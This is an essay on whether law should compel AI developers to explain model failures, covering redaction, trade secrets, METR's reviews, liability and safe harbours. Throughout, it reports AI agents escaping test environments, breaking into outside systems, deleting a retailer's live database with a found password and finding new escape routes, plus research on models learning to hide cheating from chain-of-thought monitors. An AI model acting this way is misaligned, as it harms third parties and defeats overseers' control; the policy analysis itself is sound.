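*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) raises scientific doubts about evaluation as well as doubts about independence, and funding wouldn't settle the scientific ones. They are more serious when there is so much evidence that investigators have to let AI models read most of it. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, its automated first pass set aside about 472 million that no Claude model then reviewed. If investigators checked 3,000 of these at random and found no incidents, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 contained an incident. That would still allow for as many as 472,000 transcripts with missed incidents.

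Investigators could better estimate how well a search detects familiar kinds of misconduct by planting transcripts of known incidents among the rest and counting how many the search finds. This would not measure how well it detects unfamiliar kinds. A public board could also require a developer to let a competitor's model search the same transcripts, which METR had no power to demand from OpenAI.

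## Trade secrets and redaction

An investigator can find the cause of a failure and still be unable to publish it. Developers usually justify such limits by saying that publication would help their competitors. The law protects some commercial information, but not everything a company would prefer to keep private, and it treats a confidential report to a regulator differently from publication.

### What counts as a trade secret

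The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily discover it by proper means. Most states use nearly the same definition. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive similarly covers information that specialists don't generally know, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect. Companies don't register trade secrets, so nobody tests a claim of secrecy unless someone disputes it.

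A fact that would only embarrass a company, such as staff ignoring an alert, shouldn't meet either definition, because a competitor can't use it to build a better model. But knowledge of what doesn't work can qualify. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the template for most state laws, gives the example of expensive research proving that a process fails. So a developer that found that a certain reward makes models reckless might have a trade secret, even though other developers would need that information to avoid the same mistake.

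The table lists what a causal report might reveal. The last column gives rough judgments, because courts decide such claims case by case.

| Information | What a competitor could gain | Plausibly a trade secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which sources and invented examples to use, and how to filter them | Yes for the exact mix, rarely for broad categories |
| Reward design | How to produce a useful habit or avoid a bad one | Yes for the scoring rules, less clearly for a one-sentence description |
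| Raw chain of thought | Text to train its own model on, and clues to the original training | Yes in bulk, doubtful for a few excerpts |
| Architecture | The size and arrangement of the network | Usually, if the developer hasn't published it |
| Compute budgets | How much computation to spend on each stage of training | Usually |
| Internal features | Mostly facts about one model | Sometimes, though the method of finding them may be worth more |

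A developer reveals more about its methods by explaining what in training caused a failure than by describing the sequence of events. In the retailer's case, competitors would learn nothing about how to build an agent from the fact that the agent found a password and deleted the live database. If a report traced the deletion to faulty training tasks, they would learn what kind of tasks the developer trains on, roughly how many it uses, and how it scores them. The evidence would reveal still more, because the developer might have to show examples of the tasks and results from a copy of the model retrained without them.

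Developers can describe a training cause without revealing their full training process. OpenAI told the public which reward had encouraged its models to mention goblins. Anthropic disclosed that it had left certain impossible tasks out of Mythos 5's training. A competitor couldn't reproduce either model from these accounts, but could use them to look for similar faults in its own training.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing among other things that it took the company's trade secrets. In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued, because xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally to show that it was likely to win. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that a developer resisting a causal report would have to identify the particular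 dataset or method at risk, and that "training information" would be too vague.

### When the state compels disclosure

The US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this requirement can apply to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency safety data to register its pesticides. The company objected to a law that let the agency disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

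The Court's answer depended on what the government had promised when Monsanto submitted the data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking. From late 1978, the law warned companies that their data could be disclosed. The Court found that disclosing the later data was not a taking, because Monsanto had submitted it despite the warning in exchange for permission to sell its products.

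Legislators could give AI developers the same warning, but US developers don't need a licence to release a model, so they would get less in return for disclosure. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts requirement that tobacco companies submit the ingredients of each brand, which the state could publish if doing so might reduce health risks. The court found that the requirement was an uncompensated taking. It did not accept that letting the companies keep selling a lawful product was a benefit the state could exchange for their recipes.

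That decision doesn't bind federal courts in California, New York or Illinois, and the judges in the majority gave different reasons. But the Supreme Court has also read *Monsanto* narrowly since then, stressing in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that *Monsanto* concerned hazardous substances. A causal report could resemble either precedent. A finding that a model tends to break out of its test environment is safety data, like Monsanto's, but a full list of the rewards that produced the tendency is closer to a recipe.

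Both cases threaten publication more than confidential reporting, because a secret keeps most of its commercial value if only a regulator knows it. Even if required disclosure is a taking, the usual remedy is compensation, so a state could still require it. But a state might be reluctant to risk owing a very large sum over one report.

### Reports that stay in government files

A regulator that receives a causal report may have to release it to anyone who asks. The US Freedom of Information Act gives the public access to federal records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from others. For decades, courts usually asked whether releasing such information would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), holding that information is confidential at least when its owner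 customarily keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

A developer could easily meet this standard for raw transcripts or training records, even if no one could profit from seeing them. If Congress required developers to report causes and promised unconditional confidentiality, the public might never see the reports. Congress could instead specify which parts are public. The exemption covers only information obtained from outside the government, so a public board that ran its own tests on a model would have a better chance of releasing the results.

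California's SB 53 exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services can share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies and the federal government. From 2027 it must also publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. If California required the reports to include causes without changing these disclosure rules, developers' secrets would be well protected, but other developers would learn very little.

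SB 53 lets developers redact documents they have to publish, such as safety frameworks, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The New York and Illinois laws follow much of this model. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws also restrict officials from sharing what they learn from companies' assessments of internal use. Such assessments might describe alarming behaviour that isn't a reportable incident, and the federal government would be better able to act on it than an Illinois agency.

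Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else applying the Act to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may ask only for data strictly necessary for their work and must store it securely. Article 55 applies these protections to information providers submit about serious incidents, so a provider can't refuse to report a cause merely because it is a trade secret.

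Article 78 also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena point out that the United States could learn about its own developers' incidents this way. The EU's general rules on access to documents also protect commercial interests but, unlike the American exemption, allow release when there is an overriding public interest.

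### How METR reported its redactions

METR conducted its investigations under private agreements, not under any of these laws. The agreements differed in how much control they gave the company and in what METR could tell readers about it.

| METR's publication | The company's power over the text | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work | Apart from redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions |
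| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment risk, October 2026 | Anthropic could redact anything or veto publication | Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| Study of AI research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for allowing only thirty raw excerpts from its agents' reasoning. METR marked its paraphrases with curly brackets and used angle brackets where it was unsure what the original meant, so readers can at least see which words are the agents' own. According to a footnote, OpenAI also removed some quantitative detail about the transcripts for intellectual property reasons. For the same reason, METR replaced part of the name of one of the main coordinating agents with "[big]".

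The limit on exact quantities is easier to justify than the limit on excerpts, because the quantities might reveal how long OpenAI lets its agents work, which would be useful to a competitor. Concern about distillation (training one model on another's outputs) doesn't explain the limit on excerpts well. If each excerpt had about 50 words, 100 of them would contain only 5,000 words, far too few to train a competing model. The excerpts might still contain clues to OpenAI's training methods, but METR doesn't say what OpenAI feared they would reveal.

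The most important missing information was how the behaviour arose in training. The agreement excluded this question, so METR had no training evidence to redact. A reader who saw only the reassuring statement about redactions could overlook the gap. Investigators should therefore state what they were not allowed to examine as prominently as what the company removed afterwards, which METR did in a separate part of its report.

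In November, METR was much less reassuring about the redactions in its study of research speed. It quoted Anthropic's explanation that they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so an outside expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion from METR's.

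In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. METR had seen data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the computing power used in each area, all of which Mowshowitz considers highly sensitive. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions if they were needed to get the report, but thinks Congress should subpoena the full version.

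Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK House of Commons committee, requested METR's unredacted report on November 27. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4 (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). White called the redacted information "highly commercially sensitive", without claiming that it was a trade secret, and accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report but did not prevent the company from sharing it in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

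Byrne's distinction also makes compelled disclosure easier to defend in American courts. Anthropic could reply that every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. The redactions may serve safety as well as profit, because Anthropic wants the industry to slow down, and publishing ways to speed up research could speed it up instead. But that is mainly an argument against publication, since a committee that kept the report confidential wouldn't speed up anyone's research.

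### Information that helps attackers

Anthropic has said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some information is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. A law should treat these two reasons separately because they protect different people and call for different limits.

A company can give up its own trade secret because it would bear most of the loss, but it has no similar right to publish a working method for breaking into Hugging Face, whose customers would bear the harm. Information with no commercial value can also be dangerous. If a model discovers a flaw in widely used software, the model's developer may have no interest in keeping the flaw secret, but an attacker could use it until the software's maintainers fix it.

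Secrecy on this ground should often be temporary. Once maintainers have repaired a flaw and users have installed the repair, publishing the details does little harm and helps others recognise similar attacks. But instructions for making a biological weapon would stay dangerous, because nobody can fix the underlying biology. People who need a warning shouldn't have to wait for publication. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to pass details of software vulnerabilities directly to the companies at risk.

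Some explanations of a failure would help an attacker more than others. An attacker would gain little from learning that training rewarded an agent for finishing impossible tasks. Knowing exactly which internal feature suppresses a model's refusals could help someone with a copy of the weights remove its safeguards, but would be less useful to someone who could only prompt the model. A developer that wants to redact a detail should therefore have to say who could misuse it and how, instead of marking the whole explanation as a security risk.

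### Ways to share a cause without publishing everything

The simplest compromise is a full report to a regulator and a summary for the public. This avoids most of the difficulty with takings, and it lets officials check whether the evidence supports the stated cause. But other developers, who could act on the details, see only the summary. The regulator could partly correct this by turning a secret finding into a general warning. In the retailer's case, it could advise every developer to check whether its training rewards agents for using credentials they haven't been given, without revealing any training tasks.

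Readers can better judge how far to trust the public version of a report if it describes what was removed and whether it mattered. METR usually includes such a statement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) states that its text describes every redaction important to its conclusions. But these statements can be too general. The one in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single sentence. Redactions that made no difference to METR's conclusions might also hide details that another developer needs to find the same fault in its own model.

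Delayed release suits information that quickly loses its value. A new model's compute budget may be very valuable to competitors in the first months, but much less so once several newer models have overtaken it. A law could require developers to publish the details of how training caused a failure after, say, 18 months, unless they showed that the details were still valuable. California's SB 53 requires developers to keep the redacted parts of published documents for five years, which would be long enough, but it doesn't require them to release those parts later. Delay works poorly when other developers are likely to make the same mistake in the meantime, so it would work best with an early general warning.

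On-site inspection lets outsiders see the most material without taking any of it away. METR read OpenAI's unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's offices. METR's six staff at Anthropic also work on Anthropic's premises and use its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If government inspectors worked the same way, their agency would hold fewer secrets that a hacker could steal or the public could request. But the evidence would stay with the developer, and an inspector who returned a year later to check a disputed finding would depend on the developer having kept it. A law that relied on inspection would therefore also need to require developers to preserve evidence.

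Different parts of a causal report call for different levels of disclosure. The sequence of events and most operating conditions can usually be made public once any security flaws are fixed. If the cause lies in training, the developer could publish a plain description of it and show the regulator the supporting data and retraining results. Raw transcripts could stay on site, with enough excerpts published for readers to judge the investigators' interpretation.

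### Who can check a claim of secrecy

Critics of redaction reply that companies can use secrecy to hide embarrassing information. Evidence from Anthropic's risk reports shows that the public version can leave a better impression than the private one, whatever the company's motives. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to treat some of those examples as sensitive, but readers of the public report couldn't have known that they reflected badly on its monitoring.

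*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a smaller difference, in research speed, between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

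This is weak evidence of concealment, since Anthropic also thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. The public wording was more definite than the company's own view, though not false. A causal report could mislead in the same way. A developer might publish that faulty tasks "may have contributed" to an attack while its confidential retraining results showed that they accounted for most of it.

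Only someone who has seen both versions can catch this. In a 2025 pilot, METR received redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and commented on the company's redaction decisions. For a later review of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that were missing from the public version.

A company can also leave evidence out without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 report, identified no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which it only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate. A rule that covered only redactions would miss such omissions, so a reviewer would need to compare the published explanation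 with the investigation's full evidence.

METR can reveal that a redaction mattered, but it can't restore the text, because the company has the final say. A regulator or court could have the power to restore it. In freedom-of-information cases, American judges can already read disputed documents in private before deciding whether the government must release them. An AI regulator could review disputed redactions the same way, helped by technical experts who hold no shares in the developer or its competitors. It could release the text after giving the company time to appeal.

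The regulator would need a definite test for redactions. For a trade secret, the developer could identify the exact information, show that the company had kept it secret, and explain what a competitor could do with it. For a security risk, the developer could identify the possible attack and say when the danger should end. The regulator would refuse the redaction if the only foreseeable harm was to the company's reputation.

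## Arguments for and against a legal duty to explain

Supporters of a legal duty to explain AI failures mainly want to prevent more of them. Their argument has five premises:

1. Failures of the same kind recur across developers.
2. Knowing the cause of a failure helps to prevent others.
3. Developers won't reliably supply the cause unless someone makes them.
4. Investigators can find causes well enough for the answers to be useful.
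5. A legal duty would obtain those answers at an acceptable cost.

The argument fails if any one of these is false, and the last is the hardest to defend.

### Failures that recur

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both broke into outsiders' computers during tests. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini also hacked three companies during a test run by an outside lab. After California sued OpenAI in November 2026, company spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the state was singling it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (quoted in Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). If every major lab has the problem, an explanation from one might help the others.

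Similar failures can have different causes, though. Two of Anthropic's models broke into real systems but responded differently when the company reran them with new evidence. If causes are specific to each model, Google would learn little from OpenAI's explanation.

But nobody can tell which failures share a cause until developers report causes in a form that others can compare. In one possible match from the public accounts, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their agents had faced tasks they couldn't complete and had no working way to stop. Two companies' findings are weak evidence of a general cause, but a third company could check its own tests for the same fault in a few days.

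### Explanations and simpler repairs

Investigating training could take people away from repairs that would do more good. California blames the Hugging Face attack on OpenAI's decision to test dangerous models in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment without proper oversight". OpenAI could isolate its tests, monitor them and act on alerts without knowing what training had rewarded.

Suppose that isolating a company's tests takes four person-months of work and the company has eight suitable engineers. All eight could finish in about two weeks. If the law requires an explanation within a month and six of them are writing it, the other two would need two months alone. In the meantime, the company has to stop testing or keep running tests that agents can escape.

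This is a good argument against short deadlines for explanations, but a weaker one against a duty that lets developers contain the problem first and explain it later. Simple repairs can also fail when nobody understands what they are meant to stop. In July, OpenAI blocked one route out of its test environment, and agents found another within a day of the tests restarting. Isolating the tests would not protect customers either.

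Waiting for an explanation can also delay a warning. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised, conceding that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A law would therefore need separate deadlines for notifying people and for explaining the cause, so that a developer couldn't delay notification while it investigated.

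### What developers volunteer

The best evidence against a legal duty to explain is that OpenAI and Anthropic published long accounts of their worst incidents although no law clearly required it. Developers can also share what they learn privately, through a channel that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up under an agreement its members signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot.

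The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* that information sharing has led to concrete safety improvements. It wants mandatory reporting to cover only precisely defined incidents and considers voluntary channels generally better for near misses. It warns that companies will share less if doing so could expose them to penalties, lawsuits or competitive harm.

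Outsiders can't check how much the channel achieves. The agreement covers flaws in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, and members may use what they learn to develop safer models. A reward that makes agents reckless might count as a flaw, but the public can't know whether any member has reported one. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) calls the details of the agreement's implementation and use unclear.

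Public disclosure is also uneven. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public about Gemini's break-ins, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment. Voluntary explanations may be excellent, but a regulator can't count on getting one for the next incident.

The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that OpenAI has asked California to toughen a safety law. In a June 2026 blueprint, the company also urged Congress to base a national framework on the California, New York and Illinois laws and to have it override state laws. Those three laws don't require developers to report what caused a failure, so copying them nationally wouldn't create a duty to explain.

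### Explanations written to satisfy a rule

Reruns and training records can reveal some causes, but evidence from inside the model is still weak. A developer with a deadline and no clear answer might therefore file an incorrect explanation that satisfies the regulator. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that deadlines that assume a finished root cause analysis may lead to "premature and unreliable reports".

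Hospitals have decades of experience with required explanations. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, expects them to analyse the root causes of a "sentinel event", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body, within 45 business days. Some governments have similar requirements.

*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 root cause analyses from eight years at one American academic medical centre. Only 106 proposed any solutions. The most common of the 731 proposed solutions were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reinforcing an existing policy (15.2%). Several types of event recurred during the study despite repeated analyses.

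Hibbert and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in the Australian state of Victoria, in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* They graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses and rated 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. In 72% of the analyses, investigators made no strong recommendation.

These grades reflect how much a fix depends on people remembering to do the right thing. The table gives typical hospital examples alongside possible equivalents for AI agents.

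| Strength | In a hospital | For an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Tubes that connect only to the correct equipment | Test machines with no route to the internet |
| Medium | A checklist | A classifier that blocks attempted escapes |
| Weak | More training, or a new policy | An added instruction to stay within the task |

Hospital staff can order more training immediately and cheaply, while replacing equipment takes money and senior managers' approval. AI developers face the same temptation to choose the easier fix. A company can add a sentence to a prompt in minutes, but removing a faulty reward may mean retraining the model.

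The studies show that a duty to explain doesn't by itself produce good repairs, which weakens the argument that explaining failures helps prevent them. They don't show that mandatory analysis is useless, because neither compared hospitals that had to analyse their failures with hospitals that didn't, and an event can recur even if it has become rarer. They also graded the solutions rather than the accuracy of the explanations. A hospital team may have understood exactly why a nurse gave the wrong drug and still recommended another training session.

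Unlike hospitals, AI developers can often repeat the failure. A law could require them to measure how often the model failed before and after a proposed fix, in situations the fix wasn't designed for. If an added instruction cut escapes from 40 in 100 runs to 38, the regulator could see that it had almost no effect. The law could also let developers report "cause not found", with a list of the tests they had done, so that they wouldn't have to guess at a cause to comply.

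### Liability and candour

A developer's explanation of a failure may be used against it in court. If a company reported that its staff had known for months that some training tasks rewarded break-outs, a plaintiff's lawyer could quote the report to show that an attack was foreseeable. The company would then have a reason to write its next report vaguely. It might also avoid experiments that could produce damaging results, since it can't be forced to report what it doesn't know.

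California's case against OpenAI shows how quickly a company's disclosure can become an allegation against it. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on September 29 (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued seven weeks later, on November 16. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and of misleading people about its precautions. The complaint, brought under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, also alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure the company had given the attorney general's office.

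Supporters of a duty can also cite this case. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, the state's general powers have produced little new information about causes. In the statement Barmann quoted, Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the office and would continue to share information.

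Staying silent would not have protected OpenAI from this suit. Hugging Face already knew about the attack, and the state mainly argues that OpenAI ignored warnings and removed safeguards, a claim that doesn't depend on what happened in training. A causal report could still strengthen such a case.

Even admitting that it doesn't know why a model failed can be risky for a developer. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX argue that the companies can't protect the public because they don't sufficiently understand how their own models work. Their examples include the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic had disclosed. A truthful report of "cause not found" would support such plaintiffs' argument.

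### Legal privilege

Companies can keep some internal analysis out of court. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither lets a company conceal the underlying facts.

These rules would probably give a compulsory explanation little protection. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its 2019 data breach, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even if it hadn't expected a lawsuit. A developer required by statute to write a report would likewise have to write it whether or not anybody sued.

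Lawyers have responded to this risk by having less written down. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators who deal with data breaches. They found that lawyers often tell investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or not to write a report. This leaves victims with less evidence to use in court, but it also makes it harder for the company's engineers to learn from the breach.

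A duty to explain would make developers write some explanation, but it might also lead them to run two investigations, a candid one under a lawyer's direction and a less thorough one for the regulator. To discourage this, a law could require developers to preserve and list every rerun and training comparison they ran, whoever directed the work. The regulator could then request the factual results, while the lawyers' advice about them would stay private.

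### Safe harbours

Legislators could make candour less costly with a safe harbour. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests combining one with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, and GovAI wants governments to try such arrangements out. How well one would work depends on what it protected:

- It could protect the report, so that nobody could use the developer's analysis as evidence in a lawsuit. Plaintiffs could still obtain the transcripts and training records and hire their own experts. US law already treats the official reports on air accidents in roughly this way.
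- It could reduce penalties. American pilots who report an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid punishment by the aviation regulator, unless the event was an accident or a crime.
- It could protect the conduct, so that nobody could sue over the incident at all.

Protecting developers from liability for the conduct that caused a failure would leave victims without compensation and give developers less reason to be careful. Even OpenAI hasn't asked for this. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that the company's June blueprint accepts liability for severe harms and rejects a blanket safe harbour. Khan adds that OpenAI stated this as a single principle, leaving legislators to turn it into a workable standard.

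Critics of the AI industry generally distrust special legal treatment for it. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout complains that AI companies keep proposing solutions that would place them outside ordinary law, such as immunity from rules against collusion, a regulator just for AI and an end to state laws. A safe harbour that covered only the report would be less open to this criticism, because the developer would remain liable for whatever its model did.

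The US government seems to favour reducing penalties. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, the White House task force on AI has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Hoefer notes that the task force has also put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the reporting process. But leniency from federal agencies wouldn't stop private plaintiffs or a state attorney general from suing, so a developer worried about a case like California's would still have reason to be guarded. Congress would probably have to pass a law to protect reports in every court.

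Employees need protection too. According to The Next Web's headline, Alabama's subpoena to OpenAI seeks the name of everyone at the company who raised a safety concern. Investigators may have good reasons to interview these people, but engineers who expect to be named might stop putting their doubts in writing. A law could let developers omit names from causal reports and disclose those names only to investigators.

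Nobody has measured how much a safe harbour would improve reports on AI failures, and fear of lawsuits may be exaggerated. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began disclosing medical errors to patients and offering compensation. *Liability claims and costs before and after implementation of a medical error disclosure program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims then fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and the offers of compensation may have mattered more than the explanations, but it is still some evidence that openness doesn't have to bring more lawsuits.

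### Who would have to explain

Explaining every failure could take an enormous amount of work. If each of OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control needed four people for six weeks, the company would need about 40 person-years:

80 × 4 × 1.5 months = 480 person-months

Many of those incidents may have had the same cause, so one investigation could cover several. A law could require brief reports on all incidents, and full explanations only for the most serious and for a sample of the rest. This would also partly address the Frontier Model Forum's concern that too many reports would hide the important ones.

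The cost would be hardest on smaller developers. Suppose that testing one possible training cause means retraining a model six times, three with the suspected fault and three without, at $2 million each. The $12 million total would be 0.12% of annual revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 60% for one earning $20 million. The state laws' threshold of 10²⁶ operations excludes most small companies, but a startup that crossed it would take on the new duty all at once. Khan similarly criticizes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint, comparing them to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier.

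The cost of complying could instead rise with the size of the company and the severity of the harm. The law could require every developer above the threshold to preserve its records and do simple reruns, but require only large ones to search their training data or retrain a model. A public body could pay for retraining when a small company's model has caused serious harm.

A threshold based on computing power also misses some dangerous systems. Matias and Zhang argue that the rules should account for how autonomous a system is, what tools it has and where people use it. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between machines.

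Users can retrain open-weight models, so if a modified model causes harm, the original developer may have had nothing to do with the cause. Investigators could check by giving the original and modified models the same task many times. Whoever modified the model should explain the failure if only the modified version fails, but the original developer has something to investigate if both do. Outsiders can make this comparison because the weights are public, but they usually lack the training records needed to investigate further.

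Most companies that use AI agents didn't train the models behind them. The retailer whose agent deleted its database would know what was in the prompt and the settings file, while the developer would hold the training records, so neither could explain the whole failure alone. Knowledge was similarly divided in Gemini's break-ins, because an outside lab was running the test. The obvious solution is to divide the duty. The company running the agent would report the events and operating conditions, and the developer would look for a cause in training when the incident is serious enough.

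Matias and Zhang likewise want reporting to cover the whole supply chain. They warn that New York's law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and suggest making reports cheaper to file. The lower cost would matter most to businesses like the retailer, which may have no lawyer or engineer to spare.

### Forcing better methods

Some laws have required results that industry couldn't yet deliver. In 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90% within roughly five years. The companies protested that they lacked the technology, and the government postponed the deadlines more than once. But most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. A duty to explain might similarly lead developers to keep better records, build cheaper ways to rerun long tasks and spend more on interpretability. Anthropic already does much of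 this voluntarily, so the effect would probably be greatest on companies that publish less about their failures.

The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can measure a car's exhaust without knowing how the carmaker reduced emissions, but they have no comparable instrument for measuring whether an explanation is true. Khan, discussing proposals to track AI systems that improve themselves, argues that a duty to monitor something can't bind anyone until there is an agreed way to measure it. The argument applies equally well to a duty to explain the causes of failures.

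Legislators might respond by specifying a method, and they could easily choose a bad one. A law written in 2025 might reasonably have required developers to use the model's chain of thought to explain failures. Anthropic relied mainly on that evidence for its July 2026 account of the break-ins, and later withdrew the account. Changing a binding federal rule usually requires public consultation and a justification, so an outdated method could remain mandatory for years.

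A poorly chosen method could even make the evidence less reliable. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that penalising a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought could teach it to cheat without saying so. If regulators treated a chain of thought with no mention of cheating as evidence that the model hadn't cheated, developers would have a reason to train models not to mention it.

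A law doesn't have to prescribe a method for explaining failures if regulators can judge explanations by their predictions. Suppose a developer claims that a faulty reward caused most of an agent's escapes. Before retraining, it could tell the regulator that removing the reward should cut escapes from 40% of runs to below 15%, including on tasks its engineers haven't seen. An outside tester would then run the retrained model on those tasks. A result of 35% would show that the explanation was wrong or left out something important. Developers could use any method that passed the test, and would gain from inventing better ones. The test would be much less practical for very rare failures.
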